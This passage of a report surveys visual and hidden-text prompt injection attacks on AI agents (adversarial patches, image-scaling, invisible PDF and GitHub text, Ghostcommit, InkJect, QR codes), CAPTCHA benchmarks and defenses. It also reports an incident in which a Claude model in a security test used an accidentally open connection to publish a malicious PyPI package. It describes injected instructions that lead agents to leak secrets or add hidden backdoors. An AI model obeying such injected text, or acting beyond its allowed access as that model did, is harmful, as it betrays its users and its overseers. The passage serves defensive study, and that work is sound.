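The signal in such a patch has to survive several steps that the attacker doesn't control. The agent's software shrinks the screenshot, and in these agents a separate program, called a screen parser, also draws numbered boxes around buttons and text. The user's request and the rest of the screen change from case to case. The model then has to write the command exactly, or the software may not be able to run it. For a command *y* of *n* tokens, the probability is

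P(*y*) = P(*y*₁) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The researchers used two commands, 33 and 52 tokens long, and counted an attack as successful only if the output matched exactly. Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it outputs the full 33-token command only 72% of the time and the full 52-token command only 59% of the time.

A patch made for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It sometimes worked with other requests, but never when the rest of the screen changed. The researchers then optimized patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots. On new combinations, these patches worked every time if the model always picked its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time if it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. With a different screen parser, success rates ranged from 40% to 98% when the model always picked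 its most likely token.

Switching to a different model was a much bigger obstacle. One patch, optimized on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision together, worked on all three but not on a fourth. This fits the earlier suspicion that hidden instructions transfer poorly between models.

### A patch the size of an advertisement

In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only an advertising slot or product picture, about 300 pixels on each side, on an otherwise trustworthy page. The attacker optimizes the image in that space to change the agent's next action, using an image generator to keep it looking like ordinary web content. For example, the image might make the agent click a button in an advertisement when the user asked for something else.

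They explain the effect of such a small area by the way models distribute attention. A model gives each patch of the screenshot a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If the advertisement covers *k* of *N* patches, all other scores are equal, and the attack raises the advertisement's scores by *s*, then

advertisement's share = *k* × eˢ / (*k* × eˢ + *N* − *k*)

A 300-pixel advertisement on the television page would cover about 121 of its 1,560 patches. If every patch had the same score, the advertisement would receive 8% of the attention. Raising its scores by 3 would increase that to 63%, and raising them by 5 would increase it to 93%. The prices elsewhere on the page would be unchanged but would have little influence on the answer. This is a simplification, since real models divide attention many times across many layers.

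Dai and colleagues tested 163 tasks on saved screenshots from 137 websites, using the SeeAct agent with four small open models. The models described the attacker's action in 95% to 98% of cases. In 70% to 97%, the agent also chose the kind of action and the page element the attacker intended. The tests did not carry out the action on a live site. The attacker needed full access to the model's internals, which the researchers acknowledge limits the method's use against closed commercial models.

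### From the model's output to the computer

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced the effects of similar patches through to a changed file or a stopped service. The researchers placed the patches on their own web pages and optimized a separate version for each of five open models. They tested each model on 120 cases in which the user had asked for something harmless, such as writing a short note in a terminal. They measured whether the model wrote the attacker's command, whether the agent's software accepted it as an action, and whether it had the intended effect.

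| Model | Command written | Action accepted | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the command every time but never did any damage, because it tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself. Other models surrounded the command with explanations that the software couldn't run, kept inspecting the page, or typed into the wrong window. These models were as easy to hijack as the table's first column suggests, and much of their safety came from failing to carry out the attack correctly.

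In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to installing the program the user wanted. A user who checked only the finished task would have found nothing wrong.

The patches were also very sensitive to position. In one test, a patch made the model write the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. Scrolling, zooming or a different window size could move a patch, and an advertiser has little control over these.

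### Pop-ups and patches compared

Dai and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on LLaVA-1.6, a small open model. A pop-up took about a second to make and changed the model's proposed action 29.4% of the time. A MIRAGE patch took an hour and succeeded 95.7% of the time. Thirty people also compared pairs of screenshots, one with each attack, and judged the pop-up more suspicious in 52 of 60 comparisons.

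The test favored the patches, which came out looking far more reliable. The researchers had optimized each patch on the same model they were attacking, while the pop-ups had to produce one particular action on a model that reads text less well than the leading commercial ones. In the earlier pop-up study, readable text worked on all five commercial models without any access to their internals.

| | Readable pop-up | Optimized patch |
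|---|---|---|
| Time to make | About a second | About an hour in MIRAGE |
| Knowledge needed | The user's task, for the highest rates | The internals of the target model |
| Visibility | People usually notice it | People seldom notice it |
| On the intended model | 62% to 100% of actions were clicks on the pop-up | 95% to 98% of proposed actions in MIRAGE, 20% real effects in AgentHijack |
| On other models | Similar pop-ups worked on five commercial models | Failed on a related version of Llama |

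A visible attack carries little risk for the attacker when nobody is watching the screen. Software doesn't reliably catch readable text either. When Liao and colleagues tested two existing defenses against their plainly worded attacks, the best version detected only 30%. An attacker who wants to reach many unknown agents therefore has little reason to spend an hour hiding a command from people. *Harness Matters* (2026) similarly concludes that readable injections and deceptive page design are the main practical risks, because attacks that alter pixels depend too heavily on the particular model.

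Attackers would gain more from developing patches for an open model that many people use in the same software, since they can download the model and optimize against it. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. So far, the evidence comes from fairly small or old models. Newer versions have replaced Llama 3.2, LLaVA-1.6 and the Qwen2.5 model used in MIRAGE, and none of these three studies showed a patch taking over a leading commercial agent.

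## From 2025: Hidden text, documents and QR codes

Pop-ups work on agents mainly because nobody is watching the screen, and a user who looked would usually notice them. Other attacks work even when the user is looking, because the person and the model receive different content from the same object. Text may be too faint for a person to see, software may change a picture after the person has approved it, or a file may contain text that its pages never display. The same is true of a QR code, which people can see but can't read.

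### Text too faint for people

Whether a person can read text depends on how much its brightness differs from the background's. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for websites, measures this in its accessibility guidelines as

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter color and L₂ that of the darker, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 21 and two identical colors score 1. The guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text, and people stop noticing text at all as the ratio approaches 1. A model has no such threshold built in, because it receives brightness as numbers. If letters and background differ by 5 steps out of 255, a program can multiply the difference by 50 and get text that anyone could read. A neural network can learn to do much the same.

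In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, used hidden text to attack Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background inside a picture. Comet extracted the words and mixed them with the user's question, as it had done with page text, and the assistant then followed the hidden instructions using the browser's tools. Because Comet's code isn't public, they couldn't tell whether a separate text-recognition program had read the words.

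They reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published it on October 21. Their timeline lists no reply or fix. They demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate, and it worked only if the user took a screenshot of a page containing the attack. Fellou, another AI browser they tested, partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones as soon as the user asked it to open the page.

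Faint text can also be hidden in images that people examine closely. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications), Clusmann and colleagues (2025) put written instructions into medical images and ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four models were vulnerable, including to instructions that human observers wouldn't readily notice. Such an attack could cause a model to leave a tumor out of its report. A doctor who examined the scan could catch that error without finding the hidden text, so the attack matters most where nobody repeats the model's work. The four were general-purpose models, which developers have since replaced, and a real attacker would need a way to alter a patient's images before the model received them.

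Any model that reads well can pick up faint letters in an image. Pixel changes that contain no letters are much less dependable. Published success rates for such attacks often run from 60% to 80%, but Liu and Lao (2026) object in *VisInject* that these figures combine cases where the model's output merely changes with cases where the content the attacker wanted appears in it. When they counted the latter separately, they found 19 strong injections in 6,615 tests.

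To stop a model from doing its job, it is enough to change its output in some way. In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues make nearly imperceptible changes to personal photographs before their owners share them, so that models can't easily be used to work out who or where someone is.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Shrinking a picture to fit a model's size limit replaces several pixels with one, and the new pixel depends on how much weight each original pixel gets. The grid below shows a 16-pixel picture, with brightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

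| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A program halves the image's width and height by turning each block of four pixels into one. Every block contains one white pixel and three black ones, so averaging them equally gives 25 everywhere. Programs that weight the pixels unequally get different values.

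| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% weight on each block's top-left pixel, 10% on the others | 70 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Keep only the top-left pixel | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A person looking at the original from a normal distance sees an even dark gray because the fine dots blend together. The model receives a pattern of light and dark squares, and in a larger picture such squares can form letters. The attacker works backward from the small picture to a large one that looks innocent.

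Common resizing methods weight pixels unequally. For each new pixel, nearest-neighbor resizing copies one original pixel, bilinear resizing combines four, and bicubic resizing combines 16, with some counting far more than others. If a picture shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. Unless the software smooths the picture first, these methods use about 2%, 6% and 25% of the original pixels, and the attacker can leave the rest unchanged. Milder shrinking leaves fewer pixels unused. When a 1920-by-1080 screenshot becomes 1456 by 819, each new pixel replaces fewer than two old ones. Large uploaded pictures are therefore a better target than an agent's own screenshots.

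The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on uploads in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025). A user gives an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrinks the picture, hidden instructions appear, and the assistant emails data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture but gave its model the smaller one, so a user who checked the picture would not have seen the instructions.

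Each of these attacks had to match the product's resizing method, which the company first identified by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and circles. The calendar leak also depended on the default configuration for connecting Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications. That configuration approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation request would not have kept the hidden text from reaching the model, but it could have shown the user the email before it was sent.

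The method is older than these assistants, and academic researchers had described it a few years earlier, according to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*. Its main targets were older computer vision systems that accepted only one size of picture, and a hidden picture could make them produce a wrong label. Once models could read text and use tools, the same method could deliver an instruction.

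### Documents with words that never reach the page

A PDF is roughly a list of drawing instructions, such as "put this string of characters at this position in this font, size and color." A viewer follows the instructions, while a text extractor collects the strings and usually discards the rest. White words on a white page, words in microscopic type and words underneath a picture therefore come out looking like any others.

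In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers posted online, by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, typically to give a positive review. Human reviewers couldn't see the instructions when they read the paper, but passed them on if they gave the file to a chatbot. Some of the researchers defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The discovery doesn't show that the instructions got any paper a better review.

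Emails have the same two layers. In an attack it named ShadowLeak, the security company Radware hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's research agent would read while going through a user's inbox. The leak took place on OpenAI's servers, where the user couldn't see it. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click shadowleak vulnerability*, Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, OpenAI had fixed it by early August, and Radware saw no sign that criminals had used it. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Microsoft patched similar flaws that another security company, Zenity Labs, found, while some providers dismissed them as "intended behavior".

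These attacks were demonstrations by researchers. To find out what other people hide, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million problem reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Writers on GitHub can include text that its pages don't display but that most AI agents receive in raw form. In July 2026, for example, the visible part of one Gemini CLI problem report was a complaint about a crash. The hidden part contained instructions for the AI agent that sorts duplicate reports to copy the project's access token to a place where later steps might expose it. An agent working from screenshots would not have received those instructions.

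Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub. Only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the 2,281 came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance by posting a hidden claim on a problem so that two agents wouldn't both work on it. Others told visiting agents to identify themselves, or asked an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. An earlier study they cite found hidden instructions in about 1% of résumés, roughly 600 times the rate of all such hidden text on GitHub, presumably because an applicant gains directly from a favorable reading.

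The 43 attacks were rare but targeted. Nineteen were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. When the researchers replayed all 43 offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Six attacks sent data to services popular with security researchers, so at least some of the attackers may have been testing for bugs.

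Attackers mostly used the simplest hiding place. Many demonstrations use invisible Unicode characters, which can spell out a message without displaying anything. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists an August 2025 case in which Google's coding agent Jules followed instructions written in them. But in the introductory pages of two million popular GitHub projects, Nakibly and Babo found only one such instruction aimed at an agent reading the page, which was to praise a contributor. Their count covers words hidden in a page's text but not words inside pictures, which two groups used against coding assistants in the summer of 2026.

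### Pictures that reviewers don't open

Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, published an attack called Ghostcommit on July 11, 2026. It relies more on review habits than on faint text. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes their explanation that "nobody looks at images."

The attacker proposes a change that adds an image and a file of coding conventions to a software project. The file tells AI agents to consult the image. Human reviewers usually skip the image, and AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit don't examine images by default. Once the maintainers accept the change, nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for routine work. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. It copies the project's passwords and keys into the new code as a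 list of numbers, which tools that search for leaked secrets don't recognize. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can decode the numbers.

Reviewers often don't look at the rest of a change either. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 proposed changes in 300 active public projects and found that 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

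Whether the secrets leaked depended heavily on the coding tool. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in the picture when it ran in Cursor or Google's Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the instructions but refused to follow them, as did every other model tested there. The difference might come from which files each tool loads, how it presents them to the model or what standing instructions it adds. Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS reports a response from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

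Less has been published about the other attack, InkJect. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026) traces the news reports to a July 1 press release from the security company DeepKeep. Davison's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that DeepKeep placed near-invisible instructions in a picture in a public code repository, then asked an assistant to build something based on that repository. In one test, a developer requested a simple information page for a website. The assistant also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use, and didn't mention it.

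DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. It informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but Davison's article includes no reply from either company and no success rates, only a remark that they varied. Ghostcommit makes such a list hard to interpret, because a model that follows hidden instructions in one tool may refuse them in another. The announcement calls InkJect a new class of vulnerability, although people had been hiding instructions in pictures since 2023.

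Some security tools extract the words from a picture and check them for suspicious instructions. DeepKeep found that skewing the text or distorting its perspective defeated this extraction, while the model could still read the text. Such a scanner protects a model only if it reads at least as well as the model does, and developers keep improving the model.

DeepKeep also says models accepted instructions in a picture that they would have refused as text. Cisco found no such general advantage for pictures, but it tested openly harmful requests, not harmless-looking ones such as an instruction to add a login page.

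### What a QR code returns

People cannot tell what a QR code contains by looking at it. The code is a grid of dark and light squares that represents a string of characters. A decoder finds the large squares in three corners, uses them to straighten the grid, reads each small square as a 0 or a 1, corrects any errors and returns the string.

The largest QR codes hold 2,953 bytes, or about 500 words of English, so a code can contain a page of instructions instead of a web address. The strongest error correction setting can restore about 30% of the data, but leaves less room for text. Blurring or recompressing a screenshot may disrupt finely tuned pixels, but is therefore unlikely to have much effect on a QR code.

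By convention, software treats a QR code's string as a link if it begins like a web address. Other openings mark the string as a phone number, a contact or the settings for a wireless network. The string doesn't identify who wrote it, and a sticker placed over a restaurant's code looks as official as the original.

An agent usually has to pass a QR code to a decoder, and the risk depends on what the application does with the result:

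- If the application returns the string to the model as text, an instruction in it can work like any other prompt injection.
- If the application opens links automatically, whoever made the code picks the agent's next page before the model has considered the address.
- If the application inserts the string into a command line or a database query, the string may run as a command without persuading any model, as in SQL injection.

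Some QR codes also link a new device to a messaging account, so an agent that scans one could give a stranger access to that account without reading any instructions.

Most of the evidence about malicious QR codes concerns people. In January 2022 the FBI warned that criminals were tampering with codes to divert payments and steal login details. In *QRishing*, Vidas, Owusu and colleagues (2013) put up posters with codes at 139 locations, and over four weeks 225 people scanned one and visited the website. In a smaller experiment, 85% of the people the researchers watched scan a code went on to the address.

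Few published tests have tried malicious QR codes on AI agents. VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA, for example, delivered their attacks in pop-ups, messages and posts. The results for people don't carry over to agents, because the people in the poster study scanned mostly out of curiosity, while an agent scans a code when its task or software calls for it. Agents will probably follow some malicious codes, since the model receives a decoded instruction as ordinary text, but there is no good estimate of how often.

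### Three simple checks

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If software has to change a picture, the company says it should always show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. These previews work well against resizing attacks, because the hidden words have to be legible in the small version. They do little against faint text, which remains faint in a preview. They also suit someone uploading a single picture better than someone who has given an agent a task, since nobody will inspect a new screenshot after every few clicks.

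An equal average completely removes the pattern in the grid above. But Trail of Bits advises against searching for the least vulnerable resizing method, because attacks on resizing aren't limited to the three common methods.

Software can compare the words displayed on a document's pages with the words in its extracted text. This catches only some kinds of hidden content, because people and models can both miss or both receive the same content.

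| Content | Person looking at the page | Model given a screenshot | Model given extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint words in a picture | Seldom notices | Often receives | Doesn't receive |
| White text in a PDF | Doesn't notice | Doesn't receive | Receives |
| Undisplayed comment on GitHub | Doesn't notice | Doesn't receive | Receives, if the text is raw |
| Words in a scanned page | Reads | Receives | Receives only after text recognition |
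| Contents of a QR code | Can't read | Receives only after decoding | Doesn't receive |

Differences are also very common in harmless files. The GitHub search shows how few of them are attacks.

| Stage of the search | Items left |
|---|---|
| Searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, after removal of known software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast AI model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
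| Left after removal of the projects' own template text | 5,251 |
| Aimed at AI agents, after review by hand | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

Flagging every item with hidden text would have raised about 114,000 alarms for each attack. Even after AI classification, only 32 of the 1,019 items labeled as attacks just before the manual review were real. The stronger model had put the other 11 attacks in a different category.

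Removing the hidden text works better than judging it, because the agent then reads the same document as the maintainer. In the replay experiment, no model carried out any of the attacks once Nakibly and Babo had stripped the undisplayed comments. But stripping also removes the comments that some projects use to coordinate their own agents. This drawback is growing, because the rate of those messages rose fivefold between June and September 2026. The messages are also a security problem for those projects, since anyone who can post a comment can imitate them. Stripping comments does not remove instructions in visible text or inside a picture.

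Treating decoded content as untrusted doesn't require anyone to spot the attack. The application can treat everything decoded from a picture, file or QR code as data rather than instructions, and require the user's approval before acting on it in a sensitive way. For a QR code, that means showing the full address before opening it. Because 85% of people continued after scanning, many users will probably approve without much thought, so an agent also needs limits on which sites it may open and what it may send. The approval request should state the consequence, such as "send your calendar to this address", to give the user a reason to stop even when the picture looks harmless.

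## From 2025: CAPTCHAs against general-purpose agents

Most attacks on agents work because models read so much of what is on a screen, but a CAPTCHA works only where a model still misses something. Since 2025, the programs that encounter CAPTCHAs have included general-purpose agents that were not built to solve them. Earlier solvers needed hundreds or thousands of labeled examples of a particular puzzle. A general-purpose agent opening an account for its user reads the puzzle's instructions and tries to follow them.

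### Puzzles that people solve and agents don't

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types, with tasks such as fitting a jigsaw piece, lining up a slider, counting objects or clicking icons in a given order. It left out distorted words and simple picture grids because ordinary image classifiers could already solve them. Commercial puzzles aren't public, so human designers or GPT-4o made the pictures. The agents received browser screenshots and clicked, dragged or typed until they submitted an answer.

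People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 25%, and GPT-4o 5.7%. Each agent tried each of the 20 puzzle types once, so a single puzzle could move a score by about five points. That makes the ranking of the agents unreliable, but the gap between agents and people is much too large to be chance.

Luo and colleagues also asked people to count the steps each puzzle took, including looking, planning and clicking, and the average was 2.94. For a puzzle that required clicking four icons in order, a person counted three steps, while o3 counted five because it listed memorizing the order and checking the page after each click. The researchers call this overthinking. An agent that carries out extra steps one screenshot at a time is slower and has more chances to make a mistake, though counting more steps doesn't by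 itself make it fail.

### Recognition fell first

By the end of 2025, models could reliably solve puzzles that mainly required recognition. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. The models received the picture and the instruction and replied in text, for example with click coordinates. They did well at choosing an animal, identifying a picture and following a path. They did badly at clicking objects in order, placing a dot at an exact point, marking an area, adding up dice and selecting the right patches of an image. Better instructions, worked examples and repeated attempts didn't remove these weaknesses.

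Agents probably solved recognition CAPTCHAs first because recognition is closest to what their models learned in training. Learning to match pictures with text teaches a model to recognize that a picture contains a fox, but does much less to teach it to locate the fox exactly. Grids also require less precision, since a click anywhere in the correct square counts.

Wang and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and often found that the plan was correct but the answer was wrong. A model would identify the right objects to click but give coordinates that missed them. Models also misjudged where objects were and miscounted them in crowded pictures. Puzzles that require comparing several frames were also hard. They are harder still for agents, which usually receive separate screenshots and may miss what happened in between.

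Few websites allow unlimited attempts, so Wang and colleagues used the pass rate for a single attempt to estimate the chance of passing within a fixed number of them. The same formula gives the chance that an agent clicks on a pop-up at least once during a task. A model that passes 30% of single attempts has an 83% chance of passing within five, and one that passes 5% has a 23% chance. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally hard, so it can overestimate the attacker's chances if a website blocks visitors who fail or gives them harder puzzles.

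The researchers then redesigned the animal puzzle so that it required counting and an exact location. The strongest models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%. This shows that a website can still find puzzles that a given set of models can't solve, as von Ahn and colleagues expected in 2003. Before using such a puzzle, the website would need to know how many of its human visitors also can't solve it.

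Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can do no better than its model, because tools can't help if the model can't identify where to click. This is probably too strong. An agent that can zoom in on part of the screen gives its model a clearer image, and one that receives a new screenshot after a bad drag can correct it.

### What a few pixels are worth

Exact location looks like a durable obstacle, but it may disappear quite suddenly. Suppose a puzzle accepts a click within *r* pixels of the target, and an agent's horizontal and vertical errors each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that one click lands close enough is

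P(hit) = 1 − e^(−r² / 2σ²)

and the chance that *n* clicks all do so is P(hit)ⁿ. With *r* = 10, this gives the following pass rates.

| Typical error, σ | Puzzle with one click | Puzzle with four clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 11.8% | 0.02% |
| 10 pixels | 39.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 pixels | 86.5% | 55.9% |
| 3 pixels | 99.6% | 98.5% |

An agent with a typical error of 20 pixels almost never passes the four-click puzzle. At 10 pixels, it passes 2.4% of the time, which is already above the 1% that Bursztein and colleagues used as their threshold for an insecure CAPTCHA. At 5 pixels, it passes more than half the time.

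By June 2026, agents had started to solve some of the tasks that require precision. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 lined up both sliders and jigsaw pieces correctly 98% of the time. Its lowest score was 55.5%, for clicking small icons in order, but no other agent exceeded 33% on that task. All five leading models read distorted text correctly at least 97% of the time.

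Its overall average was 90.0%. That isn't directly comparable with the 93.3% that people scored in 2025, because the puzzles were different, but it is far above o3's 40%.

### Checking how the answer was reached

To make the puzzles more realistic, Song and colleagues surrounded them with irrelevant or deceptive page content, made five of the types harder, and, for eight types, also checked how the agent had arrived at its answer. The table includes the five leading models. In the last two columns, the first figure is the model's average on the ordinary version of the same puzzle types.

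| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Ordinary to harder puzzles | Answer alone to answer and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% to 62.0% | 88.0% to 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% to 24.0% | 71.3% to 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% to 37.0% | 65.8% to 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 47.0% to 9.0% | 51.0% to 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 32.6% to 6.0% | 29.6% to 5.0% |

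Clutter had the weakest effect. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on cluttered pages, and its slider score rose from 68.5% to 100%. Irrelevant content is unlikely to have helped it align the slider, so differences of a few points in this column don't mean much.

The process check hurt Claude Opus 4.6 the most. It required signs that the visitor had worked through the puzzle, such as a continuous drag, clicks near the center of each target and only legal moves. Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to 8.75% at clicking pictures in order and from 96.5% to zero at restoring a scrambled image, but only from 63% to 60.25% on a board puzzle. The model could still work out most of the answers, but its actions broke the rules. This may be partly because agents send clicks as coordinates, without a hand moving toward the target.

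A check of this kind depends on machines moving differently from people, so better vision alone won't defeat it, but developers can reduce that difference too. Song and colleagues wrote the rules for their own simulation, and commercial services use other signals. An attacker who learned which signals a service looked for could try to imitate them, as Sivakorn and colleagues did with cookies in 2016. Strict rules could also reject people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse or whose hands shake.

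Website operators can also alter the pictures, but in a simulation in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026), this protected an operator only temporarily from a solver that kept learning.

### The model that couldn't find the odd one out

Even one of Anthropic's strongest models has had trouble with a CAPTCHA. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and it needed an account to do so.

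PyPI's bot protection was one of the clues that the internet was real. The model's reasoning included the phrase "smells like the REAL internet", but the model dismissed the idea in the next step and carried on.

The details of its struggle come from a transcript that Anthropic released, which runs to 1,022 pages (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). The data scientist Colin Fraser found the CAPTCHA episode in it (Dellinger, 2026, *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*). The model had to pick out a shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images again and again until the test expired (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*). It began to suspect that the test was "broken by design".

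The distorted letters seem to have been the easy part of the CAPTCHA, although Dellinger took the episode as proof that machines find them hard to read. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model read a distorted word correctly but got stuck on animals that looked nearly the same. It eventually passed, and Anthropic reports that it registered an account, published three versions of the package and got it onto 15 outside systems before PyPI removed it within the hour. Besides the delay from the CAPTCHA, the model spent hundreds of actions looking for an email address that PyPI would accept and a phone number to register that address.

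A model can be very good at breaking into computers and still get stuck on an odd-one-out puzzle because the two tasks require different abilities. Hacking is mostly text, and a failed command often returns an error message that shows what went wrong. The puzzle requires closely comparing pictures that a model may represent almost identically because they show the same kind of thing, such as crocodiles, and the only feedback is that the answer failed.

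Slow reasoning made this worse. InternetUA reports that even after the model had learned to solve the pictures, the CAPTCHA kept rejecting its answers because it had reasoned for too long. The CAPTCHA responds to a late correct answer much as it does to a wrong one, which could explain why the model went back and reconsidered its reading of the pictures. Long reasoning helps with most hard problems, but people can solve these animal puzzles at a glance.

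Schneier contrasts the episode with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, and finds it hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could easily be true, because they concern different models and different puzzles. In Song and colleagues' tests, a single model scored from 55.5% to 100% depending on the type of puzzle.

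The incident gives some support to hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs and argues that they still work because they make attacks slower and more expensive. A spammer who needed ten thousand accounts could not spend that long on each one. The delay does much less to stop an attacker who needs only one account, as the model did.

### Checks that fail on different visitors

Besides puzzles and risk scores, many websites use browser checks, which look for signs that a program is operating the browser. The next table shows how each method is likely to treat different visitors, given how it works.

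| Visitor | Image puzzle | Browser check | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a familiar browser | Usually passes, with some annoyance | Passes | Passes |
| Person with a new computer and no cookies | Usually passes | Usually passes | May fail |
| Blind person | Fails without an alternative | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Simple script that sends form data | Fails, unless it pays a person | Usually fails | Usually fails |
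| Agent on a company's server | Depends on the puzzle | May fail | May fail |
| Agent in its user's own browser | Depends on the puzzle | May pass | May pass on the user's history |

The last two agents could be the same model doing the same errand, but the checks may treat them differently because one uses its user's browser. That has no bearing on whether the errand is honest. Combining the checks catches more bots, but if a visitor has to pass all of them, their mistakes can add up, and the blind person and the person with the new computer would both be locked out.

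Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. Website operators may therefore underestimate how many agents they already admit.

Few comparisons of these systems have been published, and the companies that publish them tend to have a product to sell. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, for example, compared Proof of Human, a bot-detection service that Roundtable sells, with Google's reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile. It tested the five systems on a range of automated agents and reported large differences in how well they detected them.

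The company's interest doesn't make the results wrong, but anyone choosing a system from such a comparison should check how many runs it included. If a system caught an agent in 20 runs out of 20, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a system with that miss rate would have a perfect run about one time in twenty. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* states that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents in real browsers, and illustrates this with a test of OpenAI's Operator. One agent is thin support for such a general claim. A buyer would also want to know how often each system rejects people, since a system that rejected everyone would catch every agent.

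Invisible checks do have a clear advantage for the people who pass them. The United Nations University cites a case in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after invisible spam detection replaced the site's CAPTCHA. This is only one website, but its CAPTCHA may have been turning away a quarter of the people who would otherwise have signed up.

### Lettering in two layers

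Some researchers are looking for differences between human and model perception that still exist, and optical illusions are one candidate. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier test, IllusionCAPTCHA, on which models did little better than random guessing.

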